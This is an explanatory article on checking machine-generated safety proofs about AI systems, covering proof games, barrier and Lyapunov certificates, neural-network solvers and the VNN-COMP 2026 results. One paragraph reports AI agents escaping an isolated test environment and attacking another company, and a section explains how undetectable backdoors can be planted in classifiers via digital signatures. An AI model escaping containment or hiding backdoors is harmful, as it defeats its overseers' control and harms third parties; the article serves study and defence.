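# Adversarial verification of machine-generated proofs that an AI system is safe

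## Safety properties, proofs, provers and challengers

In adversarial verification, one party defends a claim, and either another party tries to refute it or a fixed set of rules is used to test it. Here the claims are mathematical statements about AI systems, for example that a given system never takes a certain kind of action. AI systems can now write proofs of such statements, but a proof may be far too long for a person to read, and it may come from a system that nobody has reason to trust. People therefore need a way to tell good proofs from bad ones without relying on the author's goodwill.

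Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) built a safety proposal on this situation in *Provably Safe Systems*. They argued that people can demand a safety proof even from an AI whose workings they do not understand, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check the proof whether or not the AI is aligned (shares its overseers' goals). They modeled the proposal on proof-carrying code (an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis), in which a program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain requirements.

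In 2023 they still counted writing the proofs among the hard parts, but progress on it has since been fast. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., produced about 200,000 lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, to verify theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis, tests several ways for AI agents to search for proofs about ordinary code. In work closer to safety, Moon and Varshney's *Containment Verification* (2026) used a pipeline of large language models to write the specification, the model and the machine-checked proof for PocketFlow, a small software framework through which AI agents act on the outside world. Their theorem covers every action the agent could issue through the framework, so it needs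 no assumption about the agent's motives.

### The parts of a safety claim

A *safety property* is a precise statement that a system never does some specified thing, or does it with at most a stated probability. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs and hardware, use a narrower definition, which *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) takes from Alpern and Schneider. Under this definition, any violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing later can undo it, so a finite stretch of a single run is enough to show it. "The system eventually answers every request" is not a safety property in this sense, because however long a request has waited, the answer could still come.

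Whether a system has a safety property depends on its surroundings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as checking whether a model S of the system satisfies a property Φ in a model E of its environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a research programme around a similar scheme. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes work of this kind under the heading "guaranteed safety by design".

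The *environment model*, a plainer name for the world model, can be anything from a few constraints on the inputs to a simulator trained on data. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a proof can relate the system's inputs only to its outputs, but a property such as "no human comes to harm" concerns what happens after the output. The *specification* is the formal text of the property, together with the assumptions under which the prover claims it.

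A *formal proof* is a finite text in which every step follows by a fixed rule from axioms or earlier steps. A *proof checker* is a program that can test each step, whatever the proof is about. The part of the checker that everyone has to trust is its *kernel*, which designers try to keep small. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. They say a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. People then have to understand that code but don't have to read the proof.

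The *prover* is the untrusted party, usually an AI, that claims the property holds and defends the claim. The *challenger* tries to show that the claim or its proof is wrong. It can be a second AI, a search program or a person, and some protocols use random questions instead. The *referee* decides who has won. It is trustworthy but too weak to redo the prover's work, and it may be a short program or a person with only a few hours.

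The literature uses "verifier" for several of these roles. For Seshia and colleagues, a verifier is a tool that takes S, E and Φ and answers yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the answer is no. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word for whatever produces the assurance, on a scale from ad hoc testing to proofs that humans can read. Kang and Kim use it for the component that checks a candidate, such as a proof checker. In the theory of interactive proofs, the verifier is the referee. Using separate terms avoids confusion. A *solver* tries to prove or refute a property of a network, a proof checker checks a finished proof, and a referee judges a game.

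### A network with two units

A tiny neural network is enough to show the game. ReLU, a very common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At most one of the two terms is positive, so the output is simply the distance between the inputs.

Suppose a prover claims, correctly, that the output never exceeds 1. The proof covers the infinitely many possible inputs with two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second term is 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If x₁ < x₂, the same argument works with the inputs swapped.

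Now suppose the prover claims that the output never exceeds 0.9. A challenger replies with the input (1, 0). The referee computes ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1, which exceeds 0.9, so the prover loses. The referee does not need to trust the challenger or know how it found the input.

### Why a counterexample is easier to show than safety

Logicians call the two kinds of statement in this example Σ1 and Π1. A Σ1 statement has the form ∃w R(a, w), which means that for the problem a, some w passes R, a check that a program can always finish. One such w, called a witness, is enough to prove the statement. A Π1 statement has the form ∀w R(a, w), which means that every w passes.

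Kang and Kim apply this to programs. They write Viol(P, x, s) for "program P, run on input x for s steps, produces a violation". The claim "P is unsafe" is then the Σ1 statement ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s), and one bad run is a witness for it. The claim "P is safe" is the Π1 statement ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s). A passed test settles one pair of x and s, so a finite list of passed tests leaves the remaining pairs open unless someone shows that the list is complete.

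Provability, however, is Σ1, because a safety statement is provable when some text exists that the checker accepts as its proof, and that text is the witness. Therefore, a search for either a proof or a counterexample, if it succeeds, ends with a finite object that a simple program can check. A proof can cover infinitely many runs because it usually rests on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out a violation. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, and the property is that it never shows 7. The invariant "the counter is even" proves this for the whole endless run, because 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd.

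Neither search is guaranteed to succeed. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. Tests of up to a million steps find nothing wrong with it. More generally, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Since a program can run any computation and misbehave only once it finishes, no procedure can confirm every safe program either.

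This limits methods meant to work on all programs. As Kang and Kim stress, it does not rule out a proof about a particular program, although any fixed theory will fail to prove some safe programs safe. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction arises in adversarially constructed programs rather than typical ones. That is more reassuring for ordinary software than for a program designed by an untrusted prover.

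A challenger's failure to find a violation does not prove that a program is safe, however well the challenger is trained. Kang and Kim show that any computable method of proposing bad inputs, combined with any computable rule for when to give up, will report "no violation found" on infinitely many unsafe programs. Better training does help the challenger find more violations before it gives up, because it tries promising inputs earlier.

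### Finite domains and their cost

Real computers are finite, and a limit on time or memory makes all these questions decidable, because a program can in principle check every case. But a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, which is too many to check when n is in the billions. Pérez-Acle proves a similar result for time. If a property concerns only a program's first T steps, any checker that is always right must run for nearly T steps on at least one program.

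ReLU networks are decidable too, even though their inputs are real numbers. Each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Fixing that choice for every unit makes the network linear, and standard methods can then find its largest output quickly. The example network has two units, which gives four combinations to try, and a network with m units has up to 2ᵐ.

Three complexity classes describe these computational requirements. They are defined in terms of polynomial growth, which is growth no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

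- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does some input violate the bound?" is in NP for ReLU networks, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) gives the reason: guess which units are active, then solve one linear program.
- coNP is the mirror image, in which every "no" has such a certificate. "Do all inputs respect the bound?" belongs there, with the counterexample as the certificate of a "no".
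- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes both NP and coNP. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), checking quantized networks, which compute with low-precision numbers, against specifications about their bits is at least as hard as anything in PSPACE.

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that checking "the output never exceeds t" is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP, even for a network with one hidden layer and a single output. The proof uses copies of the two-unit network above. It starts from a graph whose edges carry positive or negative weights and gives each node an input. For each edge, the network multiplies the distance between the two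 nodes' inputs by the edge's weight, and the output is the sum of these products. If every input is 0 or 1, an edge contributes only when its ends differ, so the output is the total weight of the edges between the 0-group and the 1-group. The output can be positive exactly when some split of the nodes has positive weight, and a graph with 100 nodes has about 2⁹⁹ splits.

This is a worst-case result, and many particular networks are much easier. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, the result also implies that no proof system has a short proof for every true bound of this kind, although every false bound has a short counterexample. Interactive proofs, in which the referee asks the prover random questions, partly avoid this difficulty but introduce a small probability of error.

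### Completeness and soundness

Any such procedure should be both complete and sound. *Completeness* means that the referee accepts a true claim from an honest prover. *Soundness* means that the referee rejects a false claim whatever the prover does, except with a stated small probability. Neither property is worth much alone, because a referee could be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

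Random testing of the example network is complete but not sound. A referee who draws 100 random inputs and accepts the claimed bound if none of them breaks it will always accept a true bound. But the inputs with an output above 0.9 fill 1% of the square of possible inputs, so the false bound of 0.9 passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. With 1,000 draws, that probability drops below 0.01%, but the prover can claim 0.999 instead. The inputs that break this bound fill one millionth of the square, and 1,000 draws miss them 99.9% of the time. No fixed number of draws is enough if the prover can choose the claim after learning that number.

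### What a challenger can attack

A challenger can dispute the property itself by offering a counterexample, such as the input (1, 0). If the counterexample is genuine, the claim is false and no proof can establish it.

A challenger can also attack the proof. Suppose the prover argues that each ReLU in the example outputs at most ½, so the sum is at most 1. The conclusion is true, but the argument fails because the first ReLU outputs 1 on the input (1, 0). Refuting the proof leaves open whether the property holds. A challenger can also attack the checker, which may accept texts that are not proofs, or the underlying theory. For Π1 statements, the theory only has to be consistent. Kang and Kim explain that if the theory proved "P is safe" and P were unsafe, the bad run would be a finite computation, so the theory could also prove that the run occurs and would contradict itself.

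The remaining target is the fit between the proved statement and the world. The formal text may fail to express what people meant, which is called *misformalisation*. If a mistake in the specification's assumptions leaves no input that satisfies them, a statement such as "the output never exceeds 0.9" has a valid proof whatever the system does. Moon and Varshney's pipeline includes a filter for vacuous specifications, but a program cannot catch every mismatch. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into Lean, uses Lean's kernel to check the proof and a judge to check the match with the original text.

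The environment model may also be wrong. If the example's inputs come from sensors and a damaged sensor reports 1.5, the output can reach 1.5, even though the theorem about inputs between 0 and 1 is still true. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes a framework for neural networks inside Lean, therefore separates the claims that Lean checks from assumptions about the software and hardware that run the network.

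Kang and Kim use the example of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment assuming that its package registry was a channel for fetching software, but the registry it deployed could also send requests to other servers. They argue that a proof that nothing could escape from the environment as modelled would have been valid, but the agents would still have got out.

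## Searching for a counterexample to the property

The most direct way to beat the prover is to show that the property is false. The challenger and prover play a game whose rules come from the formal statement. The challenger picks a value for each "for all" variable and the prover picks one for each "there exists" variable, in the order the statement lists them. The referee then computes whether the remaining condition holds, and the prover wins if it does.

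The two-unit network from the previous section, which outputs the distance between its inputs, can be used for some small games. In "for all x₁ and x₂, the output is at most 0.9", the challenger picks both inputs and wins with (1, 0). In "for every x₁ there is an x₂ that makes the output at least ½", the challenger picks x₁, and the prover always wins by answering 1 when x₁ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. The challenger wins if the order is reversed to "there is an x₂ that makes the output at least ½ for every x₁", because the prover has to pick x₂ first and the challenger can copy it, which makes the output 0.

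A winning strategy is a rule that tells a player how to reply in every situation so that the player never loses. The statement is true exactly when the prover has one. A proof shows that such a strategy exists and often states it explicitly, like the rule above for answering 1 or 0. When only the challenger moves, the proof has to show that every possible move loses.

### Alternating moves

Claims about what a controller can achieve lead to longer games. Suppose gusts repeatedly push a drone and the autopilot corrects after each one. The claim that some autopilot can keep the drone out of a forbidden zone for k rounds has the form ∀d₁ ∃c₁ ∀d₂ ∃c₂ … ∀dₖ ∃cₖ, where the challenger picks the disturbances d and the prover picks the corrections c. If the autopilot is an already trained network, its observations determine its corrections, so only the challenger's "for all" moves remain.

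Suppose every move is a choice between two options. A computer can find the winner by trying the lines of play one after another, storing only the current line and the options it has already tried. The memory needed grows in proportion to k, which puts the problem in PSPACE, but the time can grow like 4ᵏ. Games of this kind, played on logical formulas, are as hard as any problem in PSPACE, which is a textbook result in complexity theory.

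Writing down the winning strategy can also be infeasible. The prover's correction in round i may depend on all i disturbances so far, so a full table for k rounds has 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ entries, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 100 rounds. Many games have a short rule that replaces the table, but probably not all do. If a short program could always play the winning strategy, the prover could settle any such game by giving the program, and the challenger could refute a bad program by giving one line of play in which it loses. Every problem in PSPACE would then reduce to a game of two moves, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

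Safety games go on forever, and the prover loses as soon as the system enters an unsafe state. The prover can choose each reply from the current state and disturbance alone, because the earlier history doesn't affect what can happen next. To win, the prover needs a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. For every state in the set and every disturbance, there must also be a correction that leads to a state in the set. This is the invariant of the previous section with a move for the prover added. The set is usually too large to list, so the prover describes it with a formula.

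### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is such a formula. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, with the safe side at or below zero. For a system that moves in steps, it has to satisfy three conditions:

- Start: B(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in which the system can begin.
- Separation: B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- Step: if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every next state x′ that a disturbance can produce.

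Together, the conditions imply that no run ever becomes unsafe, since B starts at or below zero and no step can raise it above zero. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses the version for continuous-time systems. In this version, the third condition requires B to be decreasing along the system's path wherever B equals zero, so B cannot rise above zero.

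The claim "there is a B such that, for all states and disturbances, the conditions hold" can be treated as a game. The prover proposes a candidate B, and the challenger looks for a state that breaks one of the conditions. In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, the prover adds each counterexample to its samples of the system's behaviour and uses them to repair the candidate, while the challenger searches with full knowledge of the model. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), researchers first developed this method to generate software from templates.

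Suppose a system's state is a single number x, and its next state is x′ = 0.5x + u, where u is a disturbance between −0.4 and 0.4. The system starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 and is unsafe when |x| > 1. The prover proposes B(x) = |x| − 0.6, which amounts to claiming that |x| never exceeds 0.6. The start condition holds because 0.5 is below 0.6, and the separation condition holds because every unsafe state is above 0.6. The challenger tests the step condition at x = 0.6 and u = 0.4. The next state is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is above 0.6, so the certificate fails. Because 0.7 is still a safe state, the challenger has refuted the certificate but not the safety property.

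Raising the bound to 0.7 fails because x = 0.7 and u = 0.4 lead to 0.75. Raising it to 0.75 also fails, because the next state can then reach 0.775. Each repair halves the distance to 0.8, so a prover that only raises the bound to cover the latest counterexample will never finish. A better prover generalizes from the counterexamples. For a bound c, the worst next state is 0.5c + 0.4, which is at most c exactly when c ≥ 0.8. The challenger therefore can't find a counterexample to any bound from 0.8 to 1.

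If the disturbance could reach 0.6, the system could go from 0.5 to 0.85 and then to 1.025, which is unsafe. That run is a counterexample to the property, so no certificate exists. Repeated rejection of a prover's candidate certificates doesn't show whether the system is unsafe or the candidates are too simple. The bound of 0.8 holds again if the prover can add a controller that measures each disturbance and pushes by up to 0.2 in either direction. Always pushing against the disturbance keeps the combined push to at most 0.4, however long the system runs.

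### Neural certificates

For more complicated systems, nobody may know what form B should take, so researchers train a small neural network to be B. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested this on 13 systems with two to nine state variables. One tool they ran, FOSSIL, trains a candidate, searches for counterexamples and retrains. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 17 rounds and 48 seconds on average and succeeded in eight of ten attempts.

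Their own method does the challenger's work during training. At every step, it passes whole sets of states through the network and computes bounds guaranteed to enclose the outputs. The training error can reach zero only if all three conditions hold everywhere, so an error of zero proves that they do. The method succeeded in all ten attempts on every system and took about one second on the eight-variable one. However, it was slower than FOSSIL on a two-variable system with exponential terms, taking 19 seconds against 0.1. The ablation tests suggest that systems with complicated dynamics need deeper networks, while the number of variables matters less.

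*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) deals with a related certificate, the *Lyapunov function*. This function is zero at a system's resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Finding one proves that the system settles down. The candidate functions are ReLU networks, and the challenger divides the state space into regions on which the network is linear. A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner of the region, so checking the corners is enough to show that the function is positive. To show that the function decreases, the challenger uses *branch and bound*. It computes a conservative bound for a region, and if the bound is too loose to show whether the function decreases there, it splits the region and repeats.

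The largest system certified was an epidemic model with ten variables, which took 77 seconds including training. A robot arm with two joints has only four variables, but a neural network controls it, and the arm took 53 minutes. None of the three other tools tested produced a usable certificate for the arm.

In their measurements, violations also became harder to find as the prover's candidates improved. An early candidate for the robot arm broke the conditions in 545 regions, and each of three tools found a violation within three seconds. A later candidate broke them in only one region. Yarbrough and colleagues' tool found that region in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds, and Vibecheck had not found it after an hour. With a limit of 50 minutes, neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck would have shown that the candidate was false. Both are strong general-purpose solvers, and they took the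 top two places in the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In that competition, a tool that contradicts the others' verdict by reporting a violation has to produce the counterexample.

Ten variables is very few compared with the number needed to describe a large AI system and its surroundings. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which adds disturbances and a choice of control, warns that the computation required for branch and bound grows rapidly with the number of variables and can eventually make formal verification intractable. *SCORE* (2026) handles a linear system with 500 variables by replacing the proof with a statistical guarantee. Methods that combine neural networks with logical solvers failed on the same kind of system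 when it had more than two variables.

### What a failed search shows

In the running example, random tests nearly always miss the inputs that violate "at most 0.999", because these inputs fill only a millionth of the square. A challenger can find them much more easily by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which the output rises fastest. Where x₁ is larger than x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂, so the challenger raises x₁ and lowers x₂ until it reaches (1, 0). If x₂ is larger, it reaches (0, 1) instead. The output is 1 at both points, so the challenger disproves "at most 0.999" on nearly the first attempt.

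An untrusted prover can design a network on which gradients are useless. Pick a secret point a with ten coordinates between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

g(x) = ReLU(1 − 1000·(|x₁ − a₁| + … + |x₁₀ − a₁₀|)).

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, as in the running example. The output is 1 at a and 0 wherever the ten distances add up to 0.001 or more. Where the output is 0, the gradient is also exactly zero, so it gives the challenger no direction. A random input has a probability below 10⁻³³ of producing a positive output. However, someone who reads the weights will find the coordinates of a there in plain numbers.

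An *exhaustive search* covers all the inputs, so it proves the property if it finishes without finding a violation. The two-case proof for the running example amounts to such a search. The network is linear on each side of the diagonal, so checking the corners of the two triangles is enough.

The same search proves nothing if it stops early. Yarbrough and colleagues show that their method always gives the right answer if it can keep splitting regions without limit, but in their experiments they limited every run to an hour. When they check that the function decreases, they also leave out a box around the resting point that extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction, so their certificates cover slightly less than the full region.

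The usual way to search for counterexamples in large AI systems is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this can expose failures but cannot give a rigorous guarantee, because the attackers may have missed some. They note that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Random tests can support a bound on how often a system fails if the inputs it will meet resemble the tested ones, but someone who deliberately looks for bad inputs breaks that assumption.

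### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

The secret point a was easy to read off from the weights, but cryptography can hide the bad inputs even from a challenger who has the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the network gives whatever answer the company wants. The property "no tiny change to an application reverses the decision" is then false for every application, yet the bank's tests find nothing wrong.

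Their construction for arbitrary classifiers uses *digital signatures*. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody else can feasibly produce a valid one. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check reverses the classifier's decision. Otherwise, the classifier behaves as before. The challenger would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if the challenger can read the altered classifier's code and has seen other people's backdoored inputs.

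The proof assumes only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already depends on them. The construction does not hide the signature check, so an inspector who reads the code could notice it and become suspicious, but would not be able to trigger it.

Another construction hides even the existence of the backdoor, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. In one version, each hidden unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. An honest trainer draws these weights at random and then trains only the output layer. The dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every hidden unit and reverses the decision. Even with all the weights and the training data, no efficient algorithm can tell the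 backdoored network from an honest one unless it can solve lattice problems that much of post-quantum cryptography assumes are hard. A similar construction for ReLU networks assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept because trainers in practice go on to adjust all of a network's weights, and it is unclear whether the hidden pattern would survive. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 construction that extends hidden backdoors to a class of neural networks and language models, but requires a much stronger cryptographic assumption. The 2026 paper itself studies a stricter kind of hiding, in which even unlimited computing power could not distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones. If that holds, the attacker's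 advantage is knowing where the weak inputs are, since clean networks must have nearly the same ones. Otherwise, someone with unlimited computing power could find the weak inputs and use them to tell the networks apart.

These results limit any challenger that starts from the network alone. An efficient program that accepted honestly trained robust networks and rejected backdoored ones would distinguish the two, which the cryptographic assumptions rule out. But the assumptions don't rule out a proof supplied with the network. An honest trainer may be able to prove that small changes to an input never reverse the network's decision, and a sound checker would reject any attempted proof of that claim if it were false. This is a good reason to require a proof from the prover instead of relying on a search for counterexamples.

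The bank could instead demand a weaker proof, that the company ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this would not be enough, because the dishonest trainer in their hidden construction follows the algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank would have to supply those numbers itself or obtain them from a protocol that the company can't control.

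### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank could also try to disable any backdoor without knowing whether there is one. A little further training may not work. The 2022 paper shows that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Another option is *smoothing*, which averages the network's answers over copies of the input with small random alterations. It works if the alterations are much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but an attacker who knows how large the alterations are can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

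*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, with a proof, for mitigating a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Suppose the correct output is known to be a roughly linear function of the input, and the model is accurate on most inputs. To get an output for an input x* without querying the model there, the defender draws two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extends the straight line through the two outputs to x*. For example, suppose the correct output is 2x, but a backdoored model outputs 5 at x* = 0.3. At 0.5 and 0.9 it outputs 1.0 and 1.8, and the line through these values gives the correct output of 0.6 at 0.3.

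The defender repeats this several times and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers do no harm. The defender draws the points so that each one, taken by itself, looks like an ordinary random input. An attacker who corrupted the answers at many such points would lower the model's average accuracy, which the defender can easily measure. The number of questions does not depend on the number of inputs n, but small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor proportional to n. When the true answers contain harmless noise, errors grow more slowly in a refined version, which also prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer in either direction.

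The paper extends the method to answers that are roughly polynomial. It also covers yes-or-no inputs when a limited number of strong patterns determine the answer. In that case, the defender uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from fresh data, so the final model no longer depends on the attacker's choices.

All these guarantees depend on an assumption about the correct answers, and the paper shows that no such defence works for every kind of data. They also assume that the attacker can choose the input x* but can't influence the data. According to the paper, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied the opposite game in 2024, in which the attacker controls the data and x* is random, and found that the defender can win only in some cases. Few of the tasks people give large AI systems have correct answers known to be nearly linear or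 polynomial, so for now this defence suits much simpler models.

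## Proof certificates for neural networks

A bank that buys a network from an untrusted company could demand a proof that small changes to an application never reverse the decision. For small and medium-sized networks, a solver can look for such a proof and report "violated", "holds" or "unknown". Anyone can check a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample. A "holds" verdict can be backed by evidence called a certificate, but it usually comes without one, so the bank would have to trust the solver and whoever ran it.

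### How a solver reaches a verdict

Most solvers begin with *bound propagation*. Starting from the input ranges, they compute, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit can take. In the two-unit network of the earlier sections, which outputs the distance between x₁ and x₂, both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The difference x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between −1 and 1, and each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives an upper bound of 2 on the output. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1, because the calculation doesn't take into account that the two units can't both be positive.

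Better solvers keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If a ReLU's input s ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies on or below the line u(s − l)/(u − l). *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) shows that this line, together with the conditions that the output is at least 0 and at least s, gives the tightest convex description possible from the range alone. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so one unit outputs at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and the other at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The inputs cancel when these bounds are added, so the sum is at most 1.

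Straight lines are sometimes too loose to prove a true property. For example, the output plus both inputs never exceeds 2, because the total equals twice the larger input. At (1, 1), however, the lines permit an output of 1 although the real output is 0, so they only give a bound of 3. The solver then *splits* on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂, so the total is 2x₁, which is at most 2. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the total is 2x₂, which is also at most 2.

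Every further split can double the number of cases, so solvers split only when the bounds fail. They never have to split on a unit whose input keeps the same sign over the whole range. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the network's structure as well as the function it computes. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark in the VNN-COMP 2026 solver competition that uses a program called Relusplitter to make properties harder to prove. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units whose input can change sign.

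### The 2026 competition

The main track had 13 tools and 3,373 problems, divided into 24 benchmarks. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct verdict earned 10 points, a wrong one cost 150, and a timeout scored nothing. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. The four leading tools did as follows:

| Solver | Score out of 2,400 | Violations found | Properties proved | Penalised answers |
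|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems. Vibecheck's second place is interesting for a different reason: its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It received no penalties. Still, someone who won't accept an AI's word that a network is safe has little reason to accept the bare verdict of a solver that an AI wrote.

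The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. They included image classifiers, controllers, predictors for power grids and networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some properties of the largest network, an image classifier, allow only one pixel to change, and the image generators, with up to 68 million parameters, have only five inputs. The benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind large language models, uses two transformers with at most three layers and 76,000 parameters. The benchmark closest to chatbots uses small sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the properties cover only the classifier that takes that list as input.

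Researchers can also use certified training, which makes a network's properties easier to prove. Konstantin Kaulen built a benchmark from six image classifiers trained this way. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per classifier to check whether any small change to the pixels would alter the classification. Each run had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs (5%) timed out.

The timeout rate varied from 1.3% to 14.3%, and the higher rates make it unclear which networks are more robust. For the classifier with the most timeouts, the solver proved the property on 60.3% of the images, but the true figure would be 74.6% if the property also held on every image that timed out. For a narrower version of the same network, the range is 66.0% to 72.6%, so either could be more robust. Kaulen chose 60 of these problems for the competition, including many hard ones. α,β-CROWN settled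 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck settled 33.

### Why "holds" is hard to trust

Nobody knows the correct answer to most competition problems in advance, so when two tools disagree, the outcome depends on whether the reported counterexample is valid.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the definition of a "valid" counterexample. In earlier years, a counterexample could miss the constraints by a small tolerance, but a tolerance on the inputs changes the problem. In the running example, if a tolerance let x₁ reach 1.0001, the input (1.0001, 0) would count as a violation of "at most 1". One solver could then correctly prove the property while another refuted it with a counterexample that was valid only because of the tolerance.

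The inputs must now satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the outputs themselves with a fixed version of standard software. They still allow the output to fall short of a violation by up to 0.0001, because different programs round differently. A tool keeps its points for such a near miss, but the organisers don't use it to penalise tools that answered "holds".

A false "holds" verdict therefore loses no points unless another tool finds a counterexample. Even if every error were found, guessing "holds" would gain points on average for a tool that was right more than 15 times in 16. SobolBox comes close to guessing. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs it has found, and answers "holds" if its estimate of the output range satisfies the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On the 186 aircraft problems, SobolBox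 received credit for 115 of them and no penalties. On the image-generation benchmark, two penalties left it with no points, but it received credit for nine "holds" verdicts, while no other tool had more than eight.

Some benchmarks make errors of this kind easier to detect. The α,β-CROWN team created SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems on two networks, and planted counterexamples in some of them that standard gradient searches have difficulty finding. A "holds" verdict on a problem with a planted counterexample is wrong even if no tool finds the violation. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 logical formulas with known answers into networks. Half of them have a violation, so the benchmark can expose false verdicts of both kinds. In 2026, the organisers had not yet adopted known answers as the ground truth for scoring, but they intended to explore doing so. By contrast, the transformer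 benchmark leaves out most of the problems with counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound solvers.

The number of penalties is only a rough measure of unsoundness, because the organisers also penalise missing counterexamples. For example, Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

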